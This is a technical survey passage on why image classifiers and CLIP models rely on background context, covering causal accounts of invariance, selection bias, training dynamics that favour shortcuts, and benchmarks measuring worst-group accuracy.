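A classifier can also pass the test without being invariant. One that recognises half the cows photographed on grass and half of those photographed on sand might recognise the same cows on either ground, which would make it invariant. It might instead recognise half of all cows only on grass and the other half only on sand, so moving any cow would change its answer. The statistics are identical in both cases because each cow was photographed on only one kind of ground.

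Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, prove that no set of independences bounds how often a prediction would change. In their example of this situation, which has two binary variables, infinitely many causal models fit the same data, and only one of them is invariant.

However, accuracy does limit how many answers could change when the cows are moved. If a classifier misses a share p of the cows on each kind of ground, with p at most one half, and the cows are otherwise alike, their formula implies that moving the cows could change its answer for at most a share 2p of them. At 50% accuracy every answer could change, but at 90% at most a fifth could. The signature is therefore much more informative for a classifier that is already accurate.

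Veitch and colleagues name two other gaps. The training data may lack some contexts, such as snow, and a variable missing from the graph may influence both the context and the image. Still, in their experiments on text, training penalties based on the matching signature made predictions less sensitive to changes in context.

A useful image classifier can probably be only approximately invariant to context. Fawkes and Evans show that in almost all causal models with discrete variables, a predictor is exactly invariant only if it uses nothing that the context affects. If the context affects everything, the only invariant predictor gives the same answer every time. Grass reflects green light onto a cow's belly, for example, so an exactly invariant classifier could use very little of a photograph.

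### Does the object cause the image, or the image the label?

Which signature to look for depends on whether the label causes the image or the image causes the label, and researchers disagree about the direction. On the anticausal view, the cow causes the picture. Chaibub Neto points out that pixels cannot produce a cow. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) sets out both positions for handwritten digits. In the anticausal account, a writer thinks of a digit and then draws it.

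The same paper cites evidence from semi-supervised learning, in which a model trains on a few labelled images and many unlabelled ones. The unlabelled images usually help. If images caused labels, the argument goes, the unlabelled images should not help, because the distribution of images alone would hold no information about the rule that turns an image into a label. The evidence is indirect because it assumes that causes are independent of the mechanisms that act on them.

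Mao, Xia and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Transportability for Visual Recognition*, deliberately reverse the arrow. The label in a dataset is something an annotator wrote after looking at the image, so the image causes the label. Their graph also has an unobserved "concept", such as the idea of a wing, which influences both the image and the label:

image ← concept → label, and image → label

A search term could play a similar role. It determines which pictures annotators see, and if they also see the term, it may sway their answers.

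The two views give P(Y | do(X)) different meanings. On the anticausal view, intervening on the image, for example by editing a photograph of a cow to show a camel, does not change the animal that was photographed. P(Y | do(X)) therefore equals P(Y), the overall share of cows, which is useless for classification. On the annotator's view, P(Y | do(X)) is the probability that an annotator would write "cow" when an experimenter shows them a given picture, which is close to what a classifier should predict.

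The way images arise can change from one setting to another, for example when waterbirds start to appear on land. Mao and colleagues prove that, in their graph, such a change alters P(Y | X), which ordinary training estimates, but not P(Y | do(X)). They also prove that P(Y | do(X)) cannot be calculated from images and labels alone, because the concept is unobserved, so they add assumptions that allow a form of backdoor adjustment.

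Much of the disagreement comes from using one letter for two things. Chaibub Neto notes that the process that produces a picture differs from the process by which a person labels it. Put together, they form a chain:

animal → image → annotator's label

The correct direction of the arrow between image and label depends on where the label came from. A farmer who captions a picture "my cow" already knows what the animal is, whereas a paid annotator must identify it from the picture. Web datasets can contain both kinds of label.

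The dispute matters less than it seems for choosing a signature. Veitch and colleagues' graph for the causal direction requires X₁ to be statistically independent of the context when there is no selection, a requirement they call the main limitation of their work. Photographs of cows violate it because climate links the animal, and hence its outline, to the ground. Unconditional independence would therefore be the wrong requirement even if annotators supplied every label. If annotators rarely make mistakes, their labels nearly always match the animal, and independence given the label is approximately right on either view, as long as selection does not depend on the image.

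### Recovering P(Y | X) from selected images

A classifier that will work on unselected pictures, such as those from a fixed camera, needs the world's P(Y | X), but training supplies P(Y | X, S = 1), where S = 1 means that a picture entered the dataset. Bareinboim and colleagues give the exact condition for getting the first from the second. Without outside data or further assumptions, P(Y | X) is recoverable if and only if

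S ⊥ Y | X

in the causal graph. When the condition holds, the two probabilities are equal and no correction is necessary.

Selection on the animal and the ground fails the condition because an arrow runs directly from the animal to selection. The blurred animal on grass had a 29% probability of being a cow in the world but 78% in the dataset, and more pictures from the same source would only make the 78% more precise. The proof that this bias can't be corrected compares two worlds. In one, half the animals are cows and people post cows nine times as readily as camels. In the other, 90% of the animals are cows and people post everything. Both worlds produce the same dataset, so no method can give the right answer for both.

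Selection based only on the ground is harmless here if the image shows the ground clearly. Suppose people post 90% of all grass pictures and 10% of all sand pictures, whatever the animal. The dataset then has 720 cows and 180 camels on grass, so cows make up 80% of the animals on grass, as in the world.

Selection on the image alone also satisfies the condition, because the image blocks the path from the animal to selection. If annotators reject pictures of distant cows, such pictures become rare in the dataset, but the probability that a given picture shows a cow stays the same, provided every kind of picture has some chance of being included. This kind of selection can therefore disrupt the signature of invariance without changing P(Y | X). In practice, annotators judge the picture against a proposed label, which adds an arrow from the label to selection.

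Outside data can sometimes help. Suppose there is a variable C, recorded in the dataset, such that S ⊥ Y | X, C, and a survey of the whole population gives P(C | X). Then

P(y | x) = Σ P(y | x, c, S = 1) × P(c | x),

where the sum runs over the values of C. As an invented example, let X be just the type of ground and C the region. Animals on grass are split evenly between two regions, and cows make up 90% of them in the first and 70% in the second, or 80% overall. If people in the first region post ten times as many of their pictures, the dataset shows 88%. Weighting the regions equally, as the survey indicates, gives 80% again. The correction works because posting depends on the region and not on the animal. It would not help with people who prefer to photograph cows on grass.

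*Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics* (2019) describes a two-step procedure for recovering causal effects from selected data. The analyst first uses the rules of causal inference to rewrite P(y | do(x)) without the "do", then checks whether the selected data can supply each remaining term. If the check fails, the effect may still be recoverable another way, whereas a failed check for P(Y | X) means it cannot be recovered.

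### Forks and colliders in domain generalization

Domain generalization means training a model on some kinds of data, such as photographs and cartoons, so that it works on kinds it has never seen. Most causal accounts of it attribute spurious correlations to a fork, a hidden common cause of the label and the misleading feature. Qin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Spurious Correlation in Domain Generalization*, argue for a collider instead.

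They trained a model on coloured handwritten digits, with 90% of one digit red and 90% of another green. Its accuracy fell sharply when the test colours no longer matched the digits. In their fork graph, a hidden rule pairs colours with labels, and nothing confounds the effect of a digit's shape on its label, so they conclude that under this graph the model should have generalized. In their collider graph, the label, shape and colour all influence the embedding that the network learns, and training conditions on that embedding.

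The experiment does not distinguish a collider from a common cause. Ordinary training estimates P(Y | X), and colour helps to predict the label whatever produced the pairing. A classifier trained on cows from a wet region and camels from a dry one could fail on cows on sand in the same way, with a common cause and no selection. The collider in the paper's graph also differs from a photographer's selection, because the network computes its embedding after the images are already in the dataset.

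Qin and colleagues are more convincing when they warn that adjusting for the wrong variable can create bias. Adjusting for colour removes the bias in their collider graph but introduces bias in their fork graph, because there the image and the hidden rule both have arrows into colour. This conflict arises because they draw arrows from the image to its features. If the animal and the ground instead cause the image, conditioning on the ground blocks the non-causal path from the animal to the image, whether that path comes from climate or from selection on the animal and the ground.

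## Why training turns co-occurrence into reliance on context

A model trained on the 1,480 posted pictures has only their counts to learn from, whether climate or people's choices put the cows on grass. Even the best possible classifier for those pictures would rely on the ground. Suppose the animal's visible shape indicates the right animal 95% of the time, with errors equally common on grass and on sand. The shape then gives odds of 95 to 5, or 19 to 1, while the ground gives odds of 36 to 1. Odds from independent evidence multiply, so their logarithms, the log-odds, add.

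| Evidence | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Shape of the animal | 19 to 1 | 2.94 |
| Ground, in the dataset | 36 to 1 | 3.58 |
| Ground, in the world | 4 to 1 | 1.39 |

For a cow-shaped animal on sand, the log-odds of "cow" are 2.94 − 3.58 = −0.64, a probability of 35%, so the classifier labels it "camel". Whenever the shape and the ground disagree, the ground determines the label. The classifier therefore gets every typical pairing right and every atypical one wrong, and scores 97.3% on new pictures from the same source, the same as a rule that ignores the animal. A classifier that used only the shape would score 95% in every group, but an engineer who compared the two on held-out pictures would pick the one that relies on the ground, because its overall score is higher.

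With the world's proportions, the same animal on sand has log-odds of 2.94 − 1.39 = 1.55 in favour of "cow", because the shape outweighs the ground. As with the blurred animal, more pictures from the same source would not correct the dataset's odds, but clearer pictures might help. A shape cue that was right 98% of the time would give odds of 49 to 1 and outweigh the ground even with the dataset's proportions.

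In most photographs, however, the animal is clearly visible, and the best classifier would not need the ground to identify it. Trained networks still use the ground, and researchers have proposed several reasons.

### Some features are easier to learn

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) define a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes using that feature. In their illustration, a simple boundary based on colour separates swans from bears but fails on polar bears. A boundary based on shape is complicated but almost always works.

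One experiment tested which kind of feature networks prefer by stacking two small images on top of each other. One class had a handwritten 0 above a car, and the other a handwritten 1 above a truck. A network could reach 95.4% accuracy from the vehicles alone, yet four standard networks trained on the stacked images used only the digits. Swapping the vehicles at random between images left the networks' outputs essentially unchanged, while swapping the digits made the outputs useless.

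This preference can even reduce accuracy on familiar data. In another experiment, one simple feature predicted the correct label 95% of the time, and several complex features always did. The networks relied on the simple feature alone and reached about 95% accuracy. Without that feature, the same networks reached 100%.

Gradient descent starts with small random weights and repeatedly adjusts them in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. If a feature is higher on average for cows than for camels, the updates move the weights on that feature in a consistent direction from the first step. If cows have middling values of a feature and camels have either high or low ones, the averages can be equal, and the first steps hardly change the weights on that feature.

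LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, prove that a small network can learn a shortcut instead of the correct rule. The correct label depends on whether two binary features differ, so neither feature is informative alone. A third, spurious feature matches the label in all but a share λ of the examples. The weights on the spurious feature grow exponentially, and the network soon classifies the majority of examples, where that feature matches the label, with confidence. Confident correct answers leave almost no loss to reduce, so the weights on the two useful features nearly stop growing. If λ is small enough, the network classifies almost all of the majority correctly and almost all of the exceptions incorrectly, even with enough data to have learned the correct rule if the spurious feature were absent.

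The proof requires λ to shrink towards zero as the number of input features grows. When λ stays constant, simulations suggest that the network can learn the correct rule later, although some of its neurons go on responding to the spurious feature. LaBonte and Muthukumar also analyse an idealised single neuron. Its output first settles at log-odds of ln((1 − λ)/λ), and the weight on the correct rule then grows at a rate of

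2λ(1 − λ) × ln((1 − λ)/λ).

The cow dataset has λ = 2.7%, so the neuron would settle at 3.58, the log-odds of the ground. The growth rate would be 0.19, compared with 0.44 for the world's λ of 20%. Selective posting would therefore make the neuron learn the animal less than half as fast. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) also proves, for a simplified model of very wide networks, that a frequent and strong spurious feature is learned faster at first.

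It is unclear how far these results apply to photographs. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that earlier experiments used partly artificial images because nobody had a general definition of a feature. Grass is plausibly simpler than a cow, since grass is a fairly uniform green and cows vary in pose and colour, but Shah and colleagues only hypothesize that spurious features are simple. The training algorithm may matter too. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) compared plain stochastic gradient descent with Adam, a popular variant that adapts the step size for each weight, on data with a simple spurious feature and a complex reliable one. Models trained with Adam relied less on the spurious feature and were more accurate. However, Shah and colleagues found simplicity bias with every optimizer they tried.

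### Geometric and statistical skew

Networks also pick up context in tasks where the object is just as easy to learn, so simplicity cannot be the whole explanation. *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) finds two further causes, which it calls geometric and statistical skew, in tasks where the object always determines the label, a straight boundary separates the classes, and the context is only partly predictive.

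Geometric skew concerns the size of the weights. A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Its margin on a picture is this score, with the sign reversed if the label is negative, so a positive margin means a correct answer. When a linear classifier can separate the training data perfectly, gradient descent gradually approaches the max-margin solution, which has the smallest norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights) that gives every picture a margin of at least 1.

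In image data, the norm needed to separate the classes by the object alone grows with the number of pictures, probably because larger collections include more unusual examples. A classifier for the cow dataset could use the animal for all 1,480 pictures, or it could use the ground for the 1,440 typical pictures and put just enough weight on the animal to correct the other 40. The second solution has a smaller norm, so training tends towards it.

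Let r be the norm needed to classify only the exceptions by the object, divided by the norm needed to classify all the pictures that way. If the context feature takes the values +1 and −1, its weight in the max-margin solution is at least 1 − 2√r. With r = 0.04, the weight is at least 0.6. Changing the ground under an animal then lowers its margin by at least 1.2, enough to turn a correct answer with a margin of 1 into a wrong one. Nagarajan and colleagues tested a max-margin classifier on handwritten digits with an artificial background colour. As predicted, the more closely colour matched the label in training, the worse the classifier did on test digits with the colours reversed.

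Statistical skew arises even when the max-margin solution ignores context, because training takes so long to reach it. At first the loss is about the same on every picture, so each picture changes the weights by about the same amount. If a share p of the pictures are typical, the average push on the context weight is 2p − 1, which is 0.95 for the cow dataset and 0.6 for the world. Later steps can undo this, but they shrink as the loss falls. The influence of context relative to the object declines only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the training time, so it takes about a million steps to fall to half its value at step 1,000.

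To isolate this effect, the researchers made two copies of every image in a set, one whose spurious feature matched the label and one whose spurious feature contradicted it. They then duplicated the matching copies until they outnumbered the contradicting ones 10 to 1. Duplicates do not change which boundaries separate the classes, so they add no geometric skew. Networks trained on the enlarged set still relied more on the spurious feature, for both digits and small colour photographs.

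On such easy tasks, the harm may be noticeable only when the dataset is very lopsided. Sreekumar and Boddeti (2023), in *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them*, generated data from a causal graph and mixed in examples where an intervention had broken the link between two variables. On easy tasks, ordinary training remained accurate until these examples made up only about 1% of the dataset.

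### Memorizing the exceptions

A large network can fit every training picture, including the exceptions, without learning anything that works on new ones. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, trained networks of increasing width to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits where hair colour is correlated with gender. Average error fell as the networks grew, but worst-group error rose from 25.6% to over 60%. On Waterbirds, worst-group error was 26.6% for a small model and at least 42.4% for models large enough to fit all the training data. These models were trained with extra weight on rare groups in the loss. Without that weighting, worst-group error was high at every size.

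The proposed explanation is that training favours the solution that leaves fewer pictures to memorize. In the cow dataset, a network that relies on the ground has to memorize 40 exceptions, while one that relies on the shape, which is 95% reliable, has to memorize 74, so training would favour the ground. Among the 2,000 animals in the world, the ground would leave 400 exceptions and the shape 100, so training would favour the shape.

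Sagawa and colleagues prove a version of this for linear classifiers with many noise features, which the classifier can use to memorize individual examples. Each memorized example adds to the squared norm of the weights, so this norm grows with the number of exceptions if the classifier uses context, and with the size of the whole dataset if it uses the object. In simulations with 3,000 examples, larger models did worse on the rare groups only if those groups were small enough and the context was a clear enough signal compared with the object. When all groups were equal in size, larger models did better.

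The account therefore holds only when the object is a noisy cue, and later work supports this. Sreekumar and Boddeti found that larger networks relied more on the spurious feature when the object could not fully determine the label. When the object did determine the label but required a complicated decision boundary, larger networks relied less on the spurious feature, presumably because small ones could not learn the boundary.

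Penalizing large weights also has a less clear effect than the memorization account suggests. Sagawa and colleagues report that a stronger penalty helped the worst group in their large models. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) proves that in linear regression, the penalty that minimizes error on familiar data lies in a range where strengthening it increases reliance on the spurious feature. Tuning the penalty for held-out accuracy would therefore produce more reliance on that feature than a weaker penalty would.

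### When the object alone is enough

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, trace the problem to the usual loss function. For a picture with margin m, the cross-entropy loss is

ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ).

The logistic loss is 0.127 at a margin of 2 and 0.007 at a margin of 5. It never reaches zero, so training can always reduce it further by enlarging the margins, which leads to the max-margin solution.

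They demonstrated the consequence with a linear model. Each example had one feature equal to the label, a shortcut feature ten times as large that matched the label 90% of the time, and 298 noise features. After training on 1,000 examples, the model classified all of them correctly. On test data where the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time, its accuracy was below 40%, worse than guessing, even after 50,000 passes through the training set.

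A weight of 0.1 on the shortcut adds as much to the margin as a weight of 1 on the reliable feature, but only a hundredth as much to the squared norm. A background that fills most of the frame might have a similar advantage over a small animal. The shortcut misclassifies the exceptions, so the model fits them using the noise specific to each one. With d noise features, this raises the exceptions' margins in proportion to d but disturbs the other examples only in proportion to √d. The model had 300 weights for 1,000 examples, so neither excess size nor a complicated boundary can explain the result.

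Puli and colleagues then tried four losses that discourage large margins. In their linear task, a model can give every example the same margin only by using the reliable feature alone. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 70.8% with ordinary training to between 75.9% and 80.5%, depending on the loss. On CelebA, it rose from 72.8% to between 79.4% and 82.8%. These are averages of only two runs, but all four losses helped on both datasets. But even with the best loss, models misclassified about a fifth of the worst group, so large margins are probably only part of the cause.

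In ordinary training, changing the step size and the penalty on weights also altered worst-group accuracy on CelebA by more than 20 percentage points. Puli and colleagues suggest that large steps make training too unstable for margins to keep growing. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) gives a more direct explanation, based on a network trained on coloured digits. A neuron's use of colour built up gradually until one large update reset it, presumably after the network misclassified digits with unusual colours.

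### Matching images to captions

CLIP learns from captions instead of class labels. During training, it scores an image x against a batch of captions, only one of which belongs to it. If f is the score and τ a constant, the probability it assigns to caption cᵢ is

exp(f(x, cᵢ)/τ) / [exp(f(x, c₁)/τ) + … + exp(f(x, c_N)/τ)],

and the loss is low when the right caption gets a high probability. Training does the same in reverse, matching each caption to a batch of images.

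The best possible score for this task is, up to scaling and a constant, the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of image and caption, as *Weighted Point Set Embedding for Multimodal Contrastive Learning Toward Optimal Similarity Metric* (2024) and *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) both set out:

PMI(x, c) = ln[p(x, c) / (p(x) p(c))].

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how much more often an image and a caption occur together than they would by chance. *OODBench* (2026) states that an ideally trained model's scores rank the captions for a single image in the same order as PMI does.

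Suppose the only captions in the cow dataset are "cow" and "camel", and a picture shows nothing recognizable except grass. The PMI is ln(0.973/0.5) = 0.67 for "cow" and ln(0.027/0.5) = −2.92 for "camel". The difference is 3.58, which is again the log-odds from the ground. Dividing by p(c) removes any advantage of captions that are common overall, but it doesn't remove the link between cows and grass.

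Real captions contain more detail than the single word "cow". Xue, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) argue in *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift* that this detail can make CLIP's training more robust than training on labels. In their simplified linear model, the similarity of an image and a text is a sum over all pairs of image and text features, each weighted by the covariance of the two features in the training data. Grass in a picture therefore counts towards the word "cow" if the two often occur together. But a caption that describes the cow itself also links its varied visible details to words, which a label alone does not do. Captions from other classes can help as well. If every picture labelled "tree" shows green leaves, a captioned picture of a wolf beside a leafless tree can still teach the model that trees need not have leaves.

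If the captions are only labels, this advantage disappears. Many web captions are not much richer than labels. The caption "Daisy, last May", for example, would not help a model separate the cow in a photograph from the meadow. Xue and colleagues also cite work by Fang and colleagues that attributes CLIP's robustness almost entirely to the diversity of its training images. *From What to How* (2025) found that CLIP models are more robust to spurious correlations than linear classifiers, but not immune to them. In an example from *Concept Regions Matter* (2025), CLIP identifies a water ouzel, a bird that lives along fast streams, by the water around it.

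## How much trained models rely on context

Researchers measure a trained model's reliance on context in two ways. Some keep the object and change its surroundings, which is an intervention on context. Others compare the model's accuracy in common and rare contexts, using existing photographs. These photographs show real scenes, but those with rare contexts can differ in other ways too. For example, a cow on a beach may be further from the camera than a cow in a meadow, and a model may miss it for that reason.

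### Camera traps in new places

Beery and colleagues, whose paper opened with the three cow pictures, took the second approach. They used camera traps, fixed cameras that fire when they detect heat or movement, so no photographer chose the moment or the framing. Their dataset has 57,868 pictures from 20 locations in the American Southwest, with 15 classes of animal. They trained a standard network on pictures taken on even-numbered days at ten of the locations. It misclassified 19.1% of pictures taken at the same locations on odd-numbered days, but 41.0% of pictures from nine new locations.

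The two test sets had a similar overall mix of species, so a change in species probably does not explain the gap. But each location had its own mix, which made location a common cause of which species appeared in an image and what was behind it. If one camera recorded mostly bobcats, for example, a network could learn to associate the bushes in front of that camera with bobcats.

Cropping each picture to a box around the animal lowered the error rates to 8.1% and 19.6%, which cut the gap from 22 percentage points to 11.5. Removing the scenery outside the box may account for the reduction, although cropping also makes the animal larger. The remaining gap could come from lighting, camera angle or scenery still inside the box.

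The problem also affected biologists who wanted to use these classifiers in the field. Beery, Morris and Yang (2019), in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, report that accuracy sometimes collapsed in a new region because the backgrounds changed and unfamiliar species appeared. They proposed finding the animals with a general detector, then training a small classifier on labelled pictures from the new region. The 2018 pictures are still used for testing. *WildIng* (2026) pairs them with camera-trap pictures from the African savanna to study recognition across continents.

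### Swapped backgrounds

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) cut objects out of ImageNet pictures and pasted them onto backgrounds from other pictures, so as to change the background alone. They used nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and fish. Pasting leaves visible traces, so they compared two pasted versions of each object, one on a background from its own class and one on a background from a random class. Accuracy was 6 to 14 percentage points lower on the random backgrounds for models trained on all of ImageNet, and 13 to 22 points lower for models trained on only the nine classes. They tested whether ImageNet's finer classes or larger size explained the smaller drop and found no evidence for either.

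Models trained only on backgrounds classified 40 to 50% of normal pictures correctly, against 11% by chance. For 87.5% of the objects, Xiao and colleagues could find some background that made a model assign the object to the background's class. That figure comes from a deliberate search for the worst case, so the gap between the two pasted versions is a better guide to ordinary use. More accurate models tended to extract more information from backgrounds alone but lost less accuracy when the background changed, so a model can evidently make good use of context without depending on it.

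In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) graded the distance between object and background instead of comparing only matching and random backgrounds. They took 1,137 ImageNet scenes, used software to remove the object and fill the hole, and inserted objects from 918 classes. They measured distance by how differently ten ImageNet classifiers represent the inserted object's class and the class of the object it replaced. All 35 models they tested, including CLIP, became less accurate as this distance grew, losing about 9 to 19 points between the closest and most distant pairings.

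The curves looked different when Bersch and colleagues ranked the pairings by distance in CLIP's text embeddings or in WordNet, a database of word meanings. The decline therefore follows what image classifiers have learned to treat as similar, which may not match a person's idea of an odd pairing. For a minority of scenes, more often ones with human-made surroundings, accuracy rose with distance instead.

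They also looked inside one model, a vision transformer, which divides a picture into patches and combines their information into a single answer. In some errors, many patches still indicated the right object, so the model had lost that information while combining them. But most of the decline came from pictures in which few patches indicated the object.

The effects in single classes can be much larger than these averages. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) added random noise only to the backgrounds of loggerhead turtle pictures. The accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet network, fell by 74 points from 97%, and a CLIP model's accuracy fell by 54 points from 85%. The paper presents the turtles as an example of a class with a spurious background feature, so they are not typical, and noise may disrupt a network in ways that real scenery would not.

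### Word pairs in CLIP's training captions

Background swaps show that a model uses context, but they do not connect this to how often things appeared together in its training data. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (Qu and Xie, 2025) makes that connection for CLIP models trained on LAION-400M, whose captions are public. Qu and Xie reduced the captions to 21,718 common words and calculated the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of every pair. Unlike a raw count, PMI distinguishes words that rarely appear together from words that are rare in general.

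They then chose 200,000 word pairs, each combining an ImageNet class with something else that can appear in a picture. A language model wrote a caption for each pair, and an image generator drew it. One caption describes a blueberry muffin perched on a marksman's rifle. CLIP had to name the ImageNet class without any training on the task. Its accuracy was 14 percentage points lower for the 5% of images with the lowest PMI than for the 5% with the highest, and the correlation between PMI and accuracy was 0.97. That correlation must use accuracy averaged over many images, because a 14-point difference is too small to produce such a high correlation across individual right-or-wrong answers.

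When Qu and Xie averaged the PMI over every pair of words in the caption instead, the gap grew to 18 points. The gap shrank only slightly with model size, from 14.8 points for the smallest of four CLIP models to 13.4 for the largest.

An image generator may draw a muffin on a rifle less convincingly than a muffin on a plate, and this alone could lower accuracy for unusual pairs. Qu and Xie's next experiment avoids most of this problem. They generated pictures of the accompanying objects separately and pasted them at random positions onto real ImageNet photographs, at no more than a tenth of the photograph's size. The correlation was weaker, at 0.75, but the gap was still 10 points.

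They also trained CLIP further on pasted images to see whether it would stop depending on familiar pairs. The gap on new pasted images fell from 10 points to 1. But on the generated images, the correlation was almost the same as after further training on ordinary photographs. The model had apparently learned to handle small pasted objects but not unusual combinations in general.

Many systems that answer questions about pictures use CLIP as their visual component. LLaVA, for example, passes CLIP's output to a language model. Qu and Xie trained a version of LLaVA on top of a LAION-400M CLIP and scored each question by the average PMI of the words in the question and its answer. On each of two sets of open-ended questions, accuracy differed by 15 points between the questions with the top and bottom 5% of scores, and the correlations between score and accuracy were 0.62 and 0.70. The public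 version of LLaVA, which uses OpenAI's CLIP, had gaps of 13 and 10 points. OpenAI has not released the training data for its CLIP, but the similar gaps suggest that large web collections share many of the same pairings.

All of this evidence relies on captions to record what the pictures contain, and reporting bias makes captions unreliable. Qu and Xie also did not retrain CLIP on data with altered pairings, so they show only a correlation between co-occurrence and accuracy. Objects that rarely appear with a class may also differ in other ways, such as how much attention they draw.

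Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, tested whether CLIP could match photographs with their captions when the photographs showed combinations of objects that had never appeared together in its training data. They took the photographs from two standard captioned datasets. CLIP did about as well on new combinations as on known ones when finding the picture for a caption, and slightly worse when finding the caption for a picture. The frequency of each individual object in the training data predicted how well CLIP did.

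Differences between the two tests help reconcile their findings. Wiedemer and colleagues counted a combination as new if no training picture contained all its objects, even if every pair among them was common. A picture of a cow, a fence, a bucket and a kite could count as new even though cows and fences often appear together. Their task was also easier, because a model could use any of several objects named in a caption to find the right picture, which only had to rank in the top ten. Qu and Xie's task required CLIP to pick out one object while another competed with it.

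### Three benchmarks with known groups

Researchers who want to compare many models usually turn to datasets in which someone has already labelled the context. Three are especially common.

| Benchmark | Label | Context feature | Groups | An atypical group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Water or land background | 4 | Waterbird on land |
| CelebA | Blond or other hair | Gender | 4 | Blond man |
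| UrbanCars | City car or country car | City or country background, and a second object | 8 | Country car in a city, next to a traffic light |

UrbanCars, like Waterbirds, consists of cut-out objects pasted onto backgrounds, so the builders of both datasets decided how often each pairing occurs. UrbanCars images also contain a second cut-out, such as a traffic light for the city or a cow for the country. CelebA contains real portraits, and its link between gender and hair colour comes from the celebrities and photographs collected.

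*Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that even a CLIP model not trained on Waterbirds classified 90.8% of the dataset's images correctly overall, but only 44.9% in the worst group.

### Model size and training data

*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, July 2026) is the largest comparison so far. It tested 194 public models that match images with text, ranging from 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters and trained on 24 datasets. Each model classified pictures from ImageNet, CelebA and UrbanCars zero-shot, by comparing them with phrases such as "a photo of a person with blonde hair". The table gives Spearman correlations, which measure how closely two rankings agree on a scale from −1 to 1.

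| | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA worst-group accuracy | UrbanCars worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Larger models were more accurate on ImageNet but not on UrbanCars. Three models with 83 to 85% accuracy on ImageNet scored 86.4%, 73.6% and 31.2% on their worst UrbanCars groups, so their ImageNet accuracy was a poor guide to how well they handled unusual contexts.

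Larger models tend to have newer designs and better data, so Sarridis and colleagues also compared models that differed only in size. The larger model did better on ImageNet in 25 of 26 comparisons, by 2.6 points on average. On UrbanCars, the larger model's worst-group accuracy was 4.2 points lower on average, but it was higher in 12 comparisons and lower in 13. In one series, three models of increasing size scored 82.4%, 34.4% and 50.4%. The results vary so much that the average is weak evidence that size reduces worst-group accuracy, but there is no sign that size reliably improves it.

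The correlation between size and UrbanCars worst-group accuracy also depends on the choice of phrases. It rose from 0.05 to 0.19 when the researchers replaced their own phrases with a standard set of 80. They treat a correlation of 0.19 for image resolution as statistically significant. Poor phrases can also lower worst-group accuracy for reasons unrelated to context. If they lead a model to call too many cars "urban", its accuracy on country cars will be low against every background.

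The correlation between model size and accuracy was 0.52 for cars whose background and second object both matched their type, 0.49 when only the background conflicted, and 0.16 when both did. The correlation between the amount of training data and accuracy stayed between 0.50 and 0.61 in every group. Larger models may therefore be more accurate when one cue is misleading, but not when two are.

Sarridis and colleagues found that models trained on DFNDR-2B, a filtered dataset, averaged 78.7% accuracy on their worst UrbanCars group, while models trained on the unfiltered CommonCrawl-2.5B averaged 54.1%. They attribute this 25-point difference to "curation alone", but their other results do not support so strong a claim. Models trained on DataComp-1B, which is filtered, and CommonPool-1B, which is not, both averaged 62.0%. Those trained on MetaCLIP2-2.5B, a filtered collection drawn from web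 crawls, averaged 49.7%, less than those trained on the unfiltered CommonCrawl-2.5B.

DFNDR-2B also comes from the developers of MobileCLIP2, the model family with the best UrbanCars results, so its advantage could come from the models' design or training method. Nobody assigned datasets to models at random. Developers who filter their data carefully probably take care over other things too, which makes the developer a common cause of good data and good scores. Many of the 194 models also share a design or a training set, so they provide fewer than 194 independent observations. Filtering was associated with a large difference on CelebA, where DataComp-1B models averaged 81.1% in the worst group and CommonPool-1B models averaged 52.7%. But the DataComp-1B models were better at recognition in general, with 77.3% accuracy on ImageNet against 54.0%.

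### The dispute over CLIP

CLIP models lose less accuracy than ImageNet-trained models on most tests with unusual pictures, and many researchers took this to mean that CLIP relies less on spurious cues. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, objected that the tests favor CLIP because researchers designed them around the weaknesses of ImageNet models. CLIP learned from different data, which may contain different spurious correlations.

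CounterAnimal is a test built from photographs on iNaturalist, a website where people record wildlife. The backgrounds were labelled by hand, and the test includes only the 45 kinds of animal for which one CLIP model's accuracy varied by more than 5 points between backgrounds. For each animal, photographs with the background where the model was most accurate form the "easy" group, and those with the background where it was least accurate form the "hard" group. The model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% of those on grass.

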